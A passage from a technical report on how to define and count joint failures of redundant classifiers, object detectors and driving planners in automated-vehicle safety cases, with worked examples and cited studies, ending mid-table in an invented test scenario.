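Pooling frames with and without obstacles makes the correlation still harder to interpret. Suppose half the frames contain an obstacle, and each channel's score averages +1 on those frames and −1 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Even if the two channels' scores are independent within each group, their correlation over all frames is 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, because both channels usually score frames with an obstacle higher. *t-EER* (2023) describes the same effect in voice security, where one detector checks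 the speaker's identity and another checks for signs of a fake. The two detectors' scores correlate more strongly over all recordings than within one class. The combined system's error rates depend on both detectors' thresholds.

Joint failures can become more common even when the average correlation between errors falls. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes this pattern in panels of language models acting as judges, where wrong majorities become more common as the mean correlation between the judges' errors falls. This can happen, for example, when individual error rates rise. If each channel is wrong on 2% of demands and both channels in each pair are wrong together on 0.6%, phi is 0.29. If those rates rise to 20% and 6%, phi drops to 0.13, although joint errors are ten times as frequent.

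A correlation between scores can't replace a count of joint failures at the thresholds in use. Engineers should store the raw scores so that they can repeat the count whenever a threshold changes.

### Numerical estimates and their reference point

Some channels report a quantity, such as a distance or a probability. Analysts often correlate these channels' errors directly, and the result depends heavily on the reference they use to measure the errors.

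Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers had since become known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.742 to 0.822, with a mean of 0.771. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the mean to 0.781. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with noise.

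That conclusion needs a baseline, because both errors in a pair include the same outcome and so can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the questions resolve to yes, and two forecasters choose probabilities unrelated to the outcomes or to each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so their errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than the three models' 0.771. Spiro compares the 0.771 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

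A correlation also leaves out any bias that the channels share, because the calculation subtracts each channel's average error. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, and this contributes nothing to the 0.771. In an extreme case, two distance sensors that always read about ten metres too far, with unrelated noise, are both wrong on every demand, but the correlation between their errors is zero.

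The choice of reference point matters even more in a study of estimation questions, which ask for quantities that people can only guess at roughly. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 such questions. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too high has an error of +2. Their data give very different correlations for different comparisons:

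| Errors compared | Measured from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers by the same model | The true value | 0.906 |
| Two answers by the same model | The model's average for that question and run | −0.010 to +0.032 |
| Two answers by different models | The true value | 0.591 |
| Two models' average errors per question | The true value | 0.827 |

The first two rows describe the same kind of pair. Suppose a model's answers to one question are on average 100 times too high, and two of them are 125 and 80 times too high. Both answers are far above the truth, but one is a little above the model's average and the other a little below it. Subtracting the average removes the error that the two answers share and leaves only random variation. That variation is independent from answer to answer, so the near-zero correlation is correct, but it doesn't show whether the answers are right.

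The last row compares different models after averaging has removed most of this variation, so its correlation, 0.827, is higher than the 0.591 for single answers. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate the 0.827, and methods less sensitive to them give 0.64 to 0.67. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that shared training text, the way the questions are built or mistakes in the answer key could each produce such a correlation. They flagged 29 questions as possible mistakes in the key, and excluding them changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

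The choice of average also affects the measured correlation. Some models received two versions of the prompt in different runs. When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted only the average for each question, ignoring the run, the correlation between answers from the same run rose to as much as 0.65 in one model, because those answers shared the effect of their prompt.

For a safety case, the error that counts is the distance from the truth. The error around the average answers a narrower question, namely how much the system gains from asking the same model again. If the adjudicator averages N answers, the expected squared error is

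μ² + A + B/N

where μ is the model's overall bias, A is the variance of its average error from question to question, and B is the variance of its answers around that average. Only the last term shrinks as N grows. Teams of 30 copies reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, whereas answers that were independent and unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

Letting the copies see one another's answers made any adjudicator that relies on agreement less effective. After two rounds of revision in teams of five, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but A had hardly changed. A comparator that stops the system when two numbers differ would therefore stop it much less often, but the numbers it passed on would barely improve.

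### When a channel declines to answer

A classifier can also decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a common method in which the classifier outputs an extra label, "reject", whenever its highest class probability is below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes wrong answers but also causes more rejections. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) explains that designers can assign a penalty to each rejection, fix the share of inputs that the classifier must answer, or fix the error rate it must achieve. A fair comparison of two redundant pairs has to use the same rule for both, because a pair that answers for fewer inputs has an easier task.

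An analyst then has to decide whether an abstention is a failure, a safe output or a reason to exclude the demand. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) show in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* how much this choice changes the joint failure rate. They built classifiers that reject doubtful outputs, and for each pair they measured how often both were wrong ("double fault") and how often both rejected the same input ("double reject"). In one pair, the image networks DenseNet121 and InceptionV3 each rejected any answer with a probability below 0.8.

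On average over three image collections, DenseNet121 rejected 32.7% of images and was wrong on 5.1%. InceptionV3 rejected 27.9% and was wrong on 6.5%. Both networks were wrong on the same 4% of images and rejected the same 23%. These rates are high partly because a fifth of the test images were deliberately unfamiliar, for example rotated or noisy. The table applies each treatment to these averages. Some entries are ranges because the published figures do not show how often one network rejected an image that the other got wrong.

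| An abstention counts as | DenseNet121 fails | InceptionV3 fails | Both fail | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure | 37.8% | 34.4% | 27% to 31% | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| A safe output | 5.1% | 6.5% | 4% | 12 |
| A reason to exclude the demand | 6.4% to 8.2% | 6.4% to 10.4% | 6.4% | 7.5 to 16 |

Counting abstentions as safe outputs suits a system with a safe state, provided that an abstention triggers the safe action. If a train brakes whenever either classifier reports an obstacle or abstains, it runs into an obstacle only when both report "clear". Each abstention then counts as an unnecessary stop, or as a justified one if there was an obstacle.

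The treatment is wrong if the system carries on with whichever channel did answer. Khokhar and colleagues also test recovery blocks, which call classifiers in sequence and use the first confident answer. For two channels,

P(wrong output) = P(A wrong) + P(A abstains and B wrong)

This is between 5.1% and 7.6% with DenseNet121 first and InceptionV3 second, so counting only the 4% on which both are wrong would understate the danger. An assessor needs the count of mixed events, in which one channel abstains and the other is wrong.

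Counting abstentions as failures suits a system that has to keep running. Khokhar and colleagues give the example of aerospace, where equipment can't simply be shut down when a prediction is rejected. If both channels abstain, the system has no answer, which may be as bad as a wrong one. The joint figure then consists mostly of rejections, so to improve it, an engineer should first look at why both channels reject the same inputs.

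Excluding demands is the hardest choice to defend. In the table it raises the joint error rate from 4% to 6.4%, although the networks made the same errors, because only 62.4% of the images remain in the denominator. A reader who doesn't know that share can't convert the result back to a rate per demand. Exclusion can also make a channel that abstains on everything difficult look more reliable than it is, as with the program in Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics that aborts on every run. It is reasonable only for judging how far to trust the answers when both channels give one.

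Abstention does not make the remaining errors independent. InceptionV3 shared nearly four fifths of the errors that DenseNet121 still made, and both networks were confident on those images. Networks also do not always reject unfamiliar images. With the same threshold, DenseNet121 rejected 90% of the unfamiliar images in a collection of faces but only 26% in a collection of food. On tabular data, a decision tree never rejected anything because it gave every answer a probability of 1.

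Rejection can also discard many correct answers. In a test on detecting network attacks, one design cut a classifier's errors from 12.3% to 2.5% by rejecting 22.3% of inputs, but more than half of the rejected answers were correct. Whether each rejection would stop a train depends partly on how long a demand lasts. Khokhar and colleagues point out that railway systems exchange messages in cycles and treat a component as faulty after it has been silent for many cycles, so a single abstention might go unnoticed, while a series of them would stop the train.

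### Matching boxes to objects

An object detector reports a list of boxes, each with a label. Before anyone can call a box right or wrong, they have to match it to an object in the image. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that they cover

A detector's box typically counts as correct if its label is right and its intersection over union (IoU) with the object's true box is at least 0.5. If the two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a fraction d of its width, the IoU is (1 − d) / (1 + d). A box can therefore be off by a third of its width and still count as correct. With a threshold of 0.7, the limit is about 18%. A box that falls just below the threshold counts as two errors, a missed object and a false detection.

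The demand can be a whole image or a single object. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give an example with two detectors and an image of a person, a bike and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog. Each detector has made at least one error, so both have failed if the demand is the whole image. If each object is a separate demand, they fail together only on the dog.

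The difference grows with the number of objects. If each image contains ten objects and each detector independently misses 5% of objects, both detectors make at least one error in 16% of images, but they miss the same object in only 2.5%.

The right choice again depends on the adjudicator. If a vehicle steers around each object separately, every object is a demand, and the dog is a joint miss. If the vehicle instead stops when either detector reports anything in its path, it stops for the person in the example. A joint failure is then an image with something in the path where neither detector reports anything. The per-image version of the example, which counts an image as failed because of any error, fits neither system.

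### Coverage and certainty

Nagao and Machida use two measures. Coverage is the share of items on which at least one detector is right, and certainty is the share on which all are right. In their example both are 0 per image, while per object coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. For a test set, let O(x) be the number of items in image x, which includes the real objects and any boxes that a detector invented. Let J(x) be the number of items on which every detector is wrong, and U(x) the number on which at least one is wrong. Then

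- coverage = 1 − average over images of J(x) / O(x)
- certainty = 1 − average over images of U(x) / O(x)

An image with no items contributes zero to both averages, so it counts as perfect, and adding footage of empty road raises both measures. Images also have equal weight however many objects they contain. If both detectors miss the only object in one image and the same one of ten objects in another, coverage is 1 − (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45, although the detectors together found nine of the 11 objects, or 82%.

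They tested the measures on 2,000 images from a driving simulator called CARLA, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. They started with one detector, YOLOv8n, and added others with different designs:

| Detectors | Coverage per image | Coverage per object | Certainty per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.689 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.710 | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.751 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.771 | 0.956 | 0.628 |

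Coverage and certainty also give a beta factor for two detectors. The detectors' error rates add up to (1 − coverage) + (1 − certainty), which counts each joint error twice and each single error once. Dividing the joint error rate by the average of the two error rates gives a beta of 0.52 for the first pair with objects as demands. With images as demands, where certainty was 0.584, the same detectors and outputs give a beta of 0.82.

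The same calculation gives a beta of 0.77 for YOLOv8n and the closely related YOLOv5n, but only 0.36 for FCOS and SSD, two detectors with different designs. The average error rate is about 20% in both pairs. Design has a much larger effect here than Gottschalk and colleagues found for small image classifiers, but this result comes from a single simulated town.

Nagao and Machida state that for any voting strategy

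certainty ≤ reliability of the system ≤ coverage

They reason that no vote can recover an item on which every detector is wrong, and that no vote discards a detection that all of them got right. A simple vote cannot reach the upper limit, however. If one detector alone reports the bike and another alone reports a false box, coverage counts both items as recoverable, but a rule that only counts votes must keep both boxes or drop both, because each has one vote. The upper limit also assumes that a missing output is an error. If the system may discard its outputs and stop safely, it can avoid harm even on an item that every detector got wrong.

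The simulator results show that high coverage does not guarantee accurate detection. Nagao and Machida also ran YOLOv8n on images from up to five cameras mounted side by side. Going from one camera to five raised coverage from 0.806 to 0.903. But the mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, fell from 0.522 to 0.387 when the adjudicator kept every box from any camera, and to 0.308 when it kept only unanimous ones.

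The matching probably explains part of this fall. The study compared detections from all five cameras with the objects visible from the centre camera. An object appears in a slightly different place to a camera 30 or 60 centimetres to the side, so a good detection can fail the overlap test. Engineers with several cameras should convert the boxes to positions relative to the vehicle before matching them.

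Both measures count missed and invented objects together, although in a braking system a missed object can lead to a collision and an invented one to unnecessary braking. In a test with 100 real objects, both detectors in one pair might miss the same six objects and invent none, while both in another pair find all 100 but invent the same six boxes. If all the objects are in one image, coverage is 0.94 for both pairs. A vehicle that brakes when either detector reports an object would fail to brake for six objects with the first pair and for none with the second.

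Invented objects are also difficult to compare, because the ground truth doesn't identify them. Two detectors that both miss a dog have clearly missed the same object, but if each draws a box around a reflection on a wet road, deciding whether they invented one object or two requires a rule for matching the detectors' boxes to each other. Suppose an image has three real objects, which both detectors find, and two invented boxes of equal size, one shifted by 40% of its width from the other, so that their IoU is 0.43.

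| IoU threshold between invented boxes | Items | Joint errors | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The detectors appear to complement each other perfectly at a threshold of 0.5 but share an error at 0.4. With three detectors, the rule can also give inconsistent matches. If each box is shifted by a quarter of its width from the one before, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, both with an IoU of 0.6, but the first and third have an IoU of only 0.33. The number of joint false alarms then depends on which pair the software compares first, so the test report should specify the comparison order as well as the threshold.

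## Trajectories and learned controllers

Many times a second, a controller outputs a steering angle, a braking force or a planned path for the next few seconds. "Both wrong at the same instant" is a poor definition of coincident failure for controllers because two different outputs can both be safe, and a single wrong one rarely does any harm. Also, only one controller steers at a time, so nobody sees what the other would have done.

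### Safe plans that disagree

Suppose a box has fallen onto a wide road. Planner A steers two metres to the left of it and planner B two metres to the right. Both plans are safe, but a comparator would report a disagreement, and an adjudicator that averaged the two paths would steer the vehicle into the box. Pullum's *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications* describes the lack of a way to handle multiple correct results as one factor limiting N-version programming in practice.

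Mobileye's *Safety Methodology* argues that driving decisions, unlike perception, have no ground truth. Two people will agree on whether there is a car ahead, but they may disagree on whether to yield to it at an intersection. The most cautious decision is not always the right one, because a vehicle that crawled along every street of parked cars would be very safe but would block traffic.

Engineers often score a planner by how far its path lies from the one a human driver took. If the human passed a box on the right, two planners that pass it on the left are each about four metres off, and the test records two matching errors. A path that stays within 30 centimetres of the human's but clips the box gets a good score.

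It is better to say that a channel fails if carrying out its commands would break a stated safety condition. For following another vehicle, a simplified version of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule is

gap ≥ v × ρ + v² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the vehicle's speed, ρ its response time and b its braking, while u is the speed of the vehicle in front and B the hardest braking assumed for it. If both vehicles travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 21.6 metres. If B is only 6 m/s², 16.9 metres is enough. Two planners that both follow at 19 metres therefore fail together under the first assumption and both pass under the second.

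Mobileye aims for its driving policy, which decides what the vehicle does, to cause no accidents. Whether the policy has caused an accident depends on these assumptions. If the vehicle in front brakes harder than B, a collision may occur even though neither planner has failed by this definition. The test record should therefore state the assumed values and list such collisions separately.

### Comparing numbers within a tolerance

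An adjudicator for continuous commands cannot require exact equality. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Multi-Version Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, count wrong answers as identical when two or more programs give the same incorrect response "to a given tolerance". The tolerance is therefore part of the definition of coincident failure.

Suppose any braking between 4 and 6 m/s² is safe, and three channels output 3.0, 3.4 and 5.0 m/s². If the voter treats commands within 0.5 m/s² of each other as matching, the first two count as an identical wrong output and outvote the only safe command. If the tolerance is 0.3 m/s², no two commands match, and the same outputs count as a detected disagreement.

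Matches within a tolerance can also be inconsistent, as with overlapping boxes. If the tolerance is 0.5 and the commands are 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, the second command matches the other two, but those two do not match each other. The majority formula for labels would count this demand twice. An analyst should instead run the recorded commands through the real adjudicator and count the unsafe outputs.

A median voter passes on the middle of the three values and needs no tolerance. If the safe values form a single range,

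P(median unsafe) = P(at least two too low) + P(at least two too high)

If three channels command 3.0, 5.0 and 7.0 and only 5.0 is safe, two channels are wrong but the median is still safe. For a median voter, coincident failure should therefore mean two errors on the same side of the safe range.

The median can be dangerous when a command has several parts. Suppose planner A passes the box on the left at 10 m/s, B passes it on the right at 10 m/s, and C stays in the middle and stops. The median position is the middle of the road and the median speed is 10 m/s, so the vehicle hits the box even though all three plans were safe. An adjudicator for trajectories should select one complete plan instead of combining parts of several.

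Correct channels can also reach opposite decisions from almost identical numbers. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that nobody can guarantee consistent decisions from programs that decide by comparing the results of finite-precision calculations. Suppose a vehicle may overtake if the gap in the next lane exceeds 50 metres. Channel A calculates 50.01 metres and pulls out, while channel B calculates 49.99 and stays in its lane. Their steering commands then differ by a whole lane, so no sensible tolerance on the commands would make them match.

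Adding a tolerance to the comparison itself only moves the threshold near which the planners can disagree. If both overtook at any gap above 49.9 metres, they could disagree about gaps close to 49.9. The disagreement may also last if each planner starts each decision from its own previous one. In a test, an analyst who treats the outvoted channel as wrong would record failures that never happened.

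### Primary, guardian and fallback

In November 2024, Mobileye described a scheme for decisions with more than two options. If one system suggests turning left, another turning right and a third going straight, there is no majority. Mobileye therefore gives the systems different jobs. The primary and the fallback each plan a trajectory, and the guardian only checks the primary's trajectory. If the guardian accepts it, the vehicle follows it. Otherwise, the vehicle follows the fallback's trajectory.

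For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, this is the same as a majority vote of three. If the camera and radar outputs agree, the vehicle follows them. If they differ, the lidar output must match one of them, which gives a majority.

The equivalence extends to trajectories if "wrong" has a suitable meaning for each part. The primary or fallback is wrong if its trajectory is unsafe. The guardian is wrong if it accepts an unsafe trajectory from the primary or rejects a safe one. The vehicle then follows an unsafe trajectory in exactly these cases:

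- The primary is unsafe and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is unsafe, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is also unsafe.
- The primary is safe, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is unsafe.

Together, these are all the cases in which at least two of the three are wrong, so the majority formula from the label vote applies, with its three pair probabilities and one triple probability. The system can fail even if the two planners produce different trajectories.

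Suppose that in 10,000 encounters the primary plans an unsafe trajectory 20 times, and the guardian accepts four of these. The fallback is unsafe in one of those four encounters and in three of the other 16. The guardian also rejects 100 safe trajectories, and the fallback is unsafe in two of those encounters. The vehicle follows an unsafe trajectory 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 times. Both planners are unsafe in only four encounters, so counting only those would miss five of the nine failures.

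The guardian's error rate depends on what the primary gives it to check. A new version of the primary may make fewer mistakes, but they may be of a kind the guardian tends to accept. Engineers therefore have to remeasure the guardian's error rate after each change to the primary.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a BMW motorway system in which software calculates a separate safety constraint from each sensor channel. If the vehicle's current state violates two or more of these constraints, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory. The channels vote on a yes-or-no question even though the output is a path, so the dangerous event is that too few channels detect a real violation.

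*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) adds further fallback layers. If a new plan fails verification, the vehicle can continue with the previous one, then switch to a fail-safe trajectory, and finally make an emergency stop. The emergency stop skips verification because no fallback remains. In such a system, two unsafe plans need not lead to an unsafe action, so an assessor has to follow each joint failure through all the layers.

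### How long a channel has

A correct command can come too late. If the vehicle must receive a braking demand within 1.0 s and its two channels send theirs at 1.2 s and 1.3 s, both have failed, even though the errors that caused the delays may have occurred in different frames.

In a camera system running at ten frames per second, a channel might demand braking after detecting an obstacle in six consecutive frames. Without errors, it would demand braking at 0.6 s.

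| | Frames missed | Braking demand |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 6 | 1.2 s |
| Channel B | 3 and 7 | 1.3 s |

The channels never miss the same frame, yet both demand braking too late. If both miss the first three frames, they share three errors but demand braking at 0.9 s, in time to stop. Counting shared errors would rank these two cases in the wrong order.

The time allowed comes from the hazard. If an obstacle appears at distance d, and the vehicle travels at speed v and can brake at a rate a, then

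time allowed = (d − v² / 2a) / v − delay

where the delay covers the adjudicator and the brakes. With d = 40 metres, v = 15 m/s, a = 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.4 s, the result is about 1.0 s. At 10 m/s, it is almost 2.8 s, so demands at 1.2 s and 1.3 s are both in time. On a wet road where the vehicle can only brake at 4 m/s², the 15 m/s vehicle has 0.4 s. A single fixed window for all encounters would therefore count some harmless delays as failures and overlook some dangerous ones.

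The adjudicator determines which channel's delay matters. A 1oo2 vehicle starts braking at the earlier demand, at 1.2 s, and hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. A 2oo2 vehicle starts braking at the later demand, at 1.3 s, and hits it at 7.1 m/s. A 2oo2 vehicle can fail even when both channels meet the deadline. If A demands braking only from 0.5 to 0.6 s and B only from 0.7 to 0.8 s, the demands never overlap, and the vehicle does not brake unless the adjudicator stores the first demand.

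Some voters check timing as well as values. Aysan, Dobrin and colleagues describe one in *On Voting Strategies for Loosely Synchronized Dependable Real-Time Systems*. It waits until enough outputs arrive within a short interval of one another and then votes on their values. In simulations with five channels, this voter had a lower false negative rate in every scenario than an older voter that accepts the first majority of identical values.

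Aysan and colleagues assume that badly timed outputs never form a consensus. This rules out the coincident failure in the braking example, where the two late demands agree because they are only 0.1 s apart. To detect that channels are late together, the voter needs a deadline measured from when the hazard appears. Channels that have not yet detected the hazard cannot provide that deadline, so during testing it has to come from a separate record of the scene.

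### Runs of bad commands

Vehicles respond more slowly than the software that controls them. One wrong steering command lasting a twentieth of a second may hardly move a car, but a second of wrong commands can take it out of its lane. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues conclude in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that system failure has to depend on behaviour over successive cycles, because the controlled system can usually tolerate short bursts of errors.

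Errors also tend to cluster in successive cycles. Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1996 analysis by Strigini that gives many reasons to expect this. One reason, according to Bondavalli and colleagues, is that the inputs change gradually. Each camera image is much like the one before it, so a network that errs on one frame will probably err on the next. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (1995) warn in *Dependability models for iterative software considering correlation between successive inputs* that assuming independence between cycles can lead to significant errors. Their model also allows for repeated failures that are individually harmless but together end a mission.

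Suppose two controllers each give 100 bad commands in 10,000 frames, 20 of them in the same frames, and the vehicle can tolerate up to four bad commands in a row. The dependence ratio is 20 × 10,000 / (100 × 100) = 20. If the 20 shared errors are isolated, there are no dangerous joint failures, but if they form two runs of ten, there are two. The number of shared errors and the dependence ratio are the same in both cases.

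Treating 20 frames from two runs as 20 independent observations also makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. For 20 independent events, a 95% confidence interval on the expected number is about 12 to 31. For two events, it is about 0.24 to 7.2, so the upper limit is about 30 times the lower one.

A system can also fail even if its two controllers are never wrong in the same frame. Suppose the primary gives bad commands in frames 1 to 3. The guardian then switches to the fallback, which gives bad commands in frames 4 to 6. The vehicle could have tolerated either run alone, but it received six bad commands in a row.

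Littlewood and colleagues compare two ways of dividing a controller's operation into demands. Treating every sensor reading as a demand requires a model of the dependence between successive failures. The model must also include each program's internal memory, since programs that receive the same sensor readings may have stored different values from earlier readings. They call modelling the relation between the two programs' input sequences "hopelessly difficult" and recommend using long periods, such as a whole flight, as demands.

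A whole journey is often too long a unit for counting coincident failures of redundant controllers. If controller A fails in the first hour and controller B in the third, each could have covered for the other, but a count by journey would record a joint failure. An encounter with a hazard is usually a better unit. It starts when the hazard first requires a response and ends when it no longer does. Failures in separate encounters on the same journey may still be correlated, for example because of fog, so confidence intervals should treat the journey as the independent unit.

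Dependence figures for short intervals do not apply to longer ones. Littlewood and colleagues note that even if two programs fail independently at each step under given operating conditions, their failures over a whole mission may or may not be independent, depending on how the operating conditions follow one another. An engineer therefore cannot use a per-frame dependence ratio for whole encounters, and has to count failures per encounter from the recorded outputs.

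How long a run of failures a vehicle can tolerate depends on the rest of the system. *Better Safe Than Sorry* points out that a vehicle can get through intermittent planning failures by continuing its last trajectory, since each trajectory covers a period ahead. In simulation, the paper's layers kept commands stable even when the probability of broken trajectories was high. But an old trajectory helps only while it remains safe, so two planners that fail for three seconds at a time would be much more dangerous than two that fail equally often in single frames.

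### The channel that does not steer

When A drives and B runs in the background, B receives images of situations that A's commands helped to create. B's recorded errors can therefore overstate or understate how often B would fail if it were driving.

In the earlier example, an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s. If A is driving and commands braking at 0.5 s, the vehicle has slowed to 12.6 m/s and is 21 metres from the obstacle by the time B commands braking at 1.3 s. From there, the vehicle would need 18.3 metres to respond and stop, so a test that scores B against the recorded situation marks its command as safe. If B had been driving, the vehicle would still have been travelling at 15 m/s at 1.3 s and would have hit the obstacle at 7.1 m/s.

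Replay can also make B look worse than it is. If B had been in control, it might have changed lanes earlier and never met the obstacle that it appears to mishandle in the recording.

Replay is more suitable for perception than for planners, because whether there is a pedestrian in a recorded image does not depend on which channel was steering. Mobileye validates components such as vehicle and pedestrian detection this way, using data from billions of miles of driving. For planners, the recording becomes less relevant as soon as the background channel's planned action differs from the one the vehicle carried out.

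A closed-loop test, in which a channel's commands affect its next inputs, avoids this problem. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one able to drive on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar alone. Such vehicles can provide evidence of how each channel performs when it is in control. But they meet different traffic, so their records cannot show how often both channels would fail in the same encounter.

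In simulation, engineers can start both channels from the same situation. They restore the recorded scene at the beginning of an encounter and let A drive to the end, then restore it again and let B drive. If both runs break the safety condition, the encounter is a joint failure. The other road users must react to the simulated vehicle, because a car that repeats its recorded path may hit the simulated vehicle if it takes a different route from the original.

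This test fits a requirement in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. According to the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, each channel must meet the initial safety requirement by itself before engineers can use redundancy to lower the required integrity level. But separate runs leave out the guardian's mistakes and the moment of switching. A fallback that is safe when it drives from the start of an encounter may have no safe path left if it takes over when the primary is halfway past an obstacle.

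Simulating the whole system, including its adjudicator, captures these effects. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several architectures this way, injecting faults such as incorrect predictions into the first channel or the first two. When both channels represented their surroundings incorrectly, the architectures with only two channels had more collisions. They still avoided a collision in two of the seven tests, in one case because the fallback's braking had left enough distance to a merging vehicle. So an accident does not always follow, even when both channels are faulty throughout an encounter.

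A third channel, even with limited functions, clearly improved availability, meaning the system's ability to keep driving. An architecture that relied on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules failed to maintain availability in every test where an object stayed in front of the vehicle. It also braked at 8 m/s², which the three-channel design needed only in some of the faster runs of one test.

These results show what happens if both channels have a fault. They do not show how often that happens, because the experimenters decided when to inject the faults. An accident rate requires both quantities:

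accidents per encounter from joint faults = P(both faulty) × P(accident, given both faulty)

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of logs | Whether both channels misread the same recorded scene | What would have happened with the background channel in control |
| Each channel alone in simulation, from the same start | Whether each would have broken the safety condition | Guardian errors and the effects of switching |
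| Whole system in simulation | Whether the system avoids harm in the simulated encounter | Real failure rates, and shared causes missing from the simulator |

Simulated fog that affects the camera but not the lidar makes the two sensors look more independent than they are on the road. Replaying real sensor data from foggy drives can reveal this error, so replay is still useful for checking the simulator.

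### Accidents in the road-hazard model

A vehicle normally needs both perception and driving policy to work, so they are not redundant channels. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models how failures of each lead to accidents. Only one path to an accident in the model requires both to fail on the same hazard. A policy failure after correct and timely detection is enough by itself to cause an accident.

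The model has eight states, which combine the car's location (at an intersection or between intersections), its speed (fast or slow, divided at 15 m/s), and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. Popov and colleagues estimated the rates of moving between states from recorded human driving. They counted any deceleration of at least 2 m/s² as braking, so a "hazard" can be an ordinary event. In the model, a car driving fast between intersections meets hundreds of hazards an hour.

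When a hazard appears, perception detects it either immediately or after a short delay, which averages 0.8 s in fast driving between intersections. The policy then responds correctly or fails, and an accident ends the simulated journey. The table gives the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving when failures can occur in all four hazardous states.

| Failures in the model | Serious accident | Minor accident |
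|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 in 1,000 hazards; policy perfect after timely detection | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception perfect; policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ | 1.2% | just over 2% |
| Perception overlooks 1 in 10,000 hazards; policy fails only after late detection, at a rate of 10⁻³ | about 0.01% | about 0.01% |

The last row shows the joint path alone. When Popov and colleagues allowed both kinds of policy failure, the policy's failure rate after timely detection determined almost the whole result. In one experiment, the policy failed 1,000 times as often after a late detection as after a timely one, a dependence ratio of about 1,000. The joint path still contributed only about 1% as much risk as the policy alone, because perception overlooked one hazard in 100,000.

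That result follows from the chosen numbers. The published probabilities are consistent with policy failure rates per hour, like the other rates in the model. At a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, only about one late detection in a million leads to an accident during a four-second braking episode. If one late detection in 1,000 led to an accident, the rate would be 0.9 per hour. The joint path would then cause about nine times as many accidents as the policy alone, with perception overlooking one hazard in 10,000 and the policy otherwise failing at 10⁻⁵ per hour.

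Popov and colleagues say that some of these rates may be impossible to measure accurately, so they try a range of values. This helps show which rates matter, but the conclusion that joint failures matter little holds only within the range they tried.

The harm from failures also depends on where they occur. At high speed, a given rate of perception failures did more harm between intersections than at them, while at low speed it did more harm at intersections. A joint failure rate averaged over all encounters could therefore hide that two channels share their errors mainly where the consequences are worst.

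The most important detail for redundant controllers is that the model's driving policy includes both the planner and the safety monitor that checks it. A policy failure therefore means that the planner chose an unsafe action and the monitor did not prevent the accident. The policy failure rate, which has the largest effect on the results, is a rate of coincident failure, and the model takes it as a single number.

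*The Safety Shell* injects its faults, and Popov and colleagues assume a range of failure rates for the policy, so neither measures how often two planners, or a planner and its monitor, fail in the same encounter. Measuring this requires running real, unaltered controllers from the same large set of starting situations and counting the encounters in which both break the safety condition.

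## One test set scored under several definitions

The following test is invented. Two equally good classifiers, A and B, label 10,000 frames from a delivery vehicle's camera as "person", "vehicle" or "clear". There is an obstacle, either a person or another vehicle, in 2,000 of the frames, and the lane is clear in the other 8,000. Each classifier makes 300 errors, and both are wrong on 60 frames:

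| Error | By each classifier | Both wrong | Same wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss: "clear" for an obstacle | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| Confusion: "person" for a vehicle, or "vehicle" for a person | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| False alarm: "person" or "vehicle" for a clear lane | 160 | 20 | 12 |
| A miss by one classifier and a confusion by the other | – | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 48 |

Two misses always match because both labels are "clear". Two confusions on the same frame also match, because there is only one wrong obstacle label. Two false alarms match only if both classifiers report the same kind of obstacle.

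### Four beta factors from one test

| Joint event | Joint errors | Errors by one classifier | Beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 60 | 300 | 0.20 |
| Both give the same wrong label | 48 | 300 | 0.16 |
| Both miss | 16 | 40 | 0.40 |
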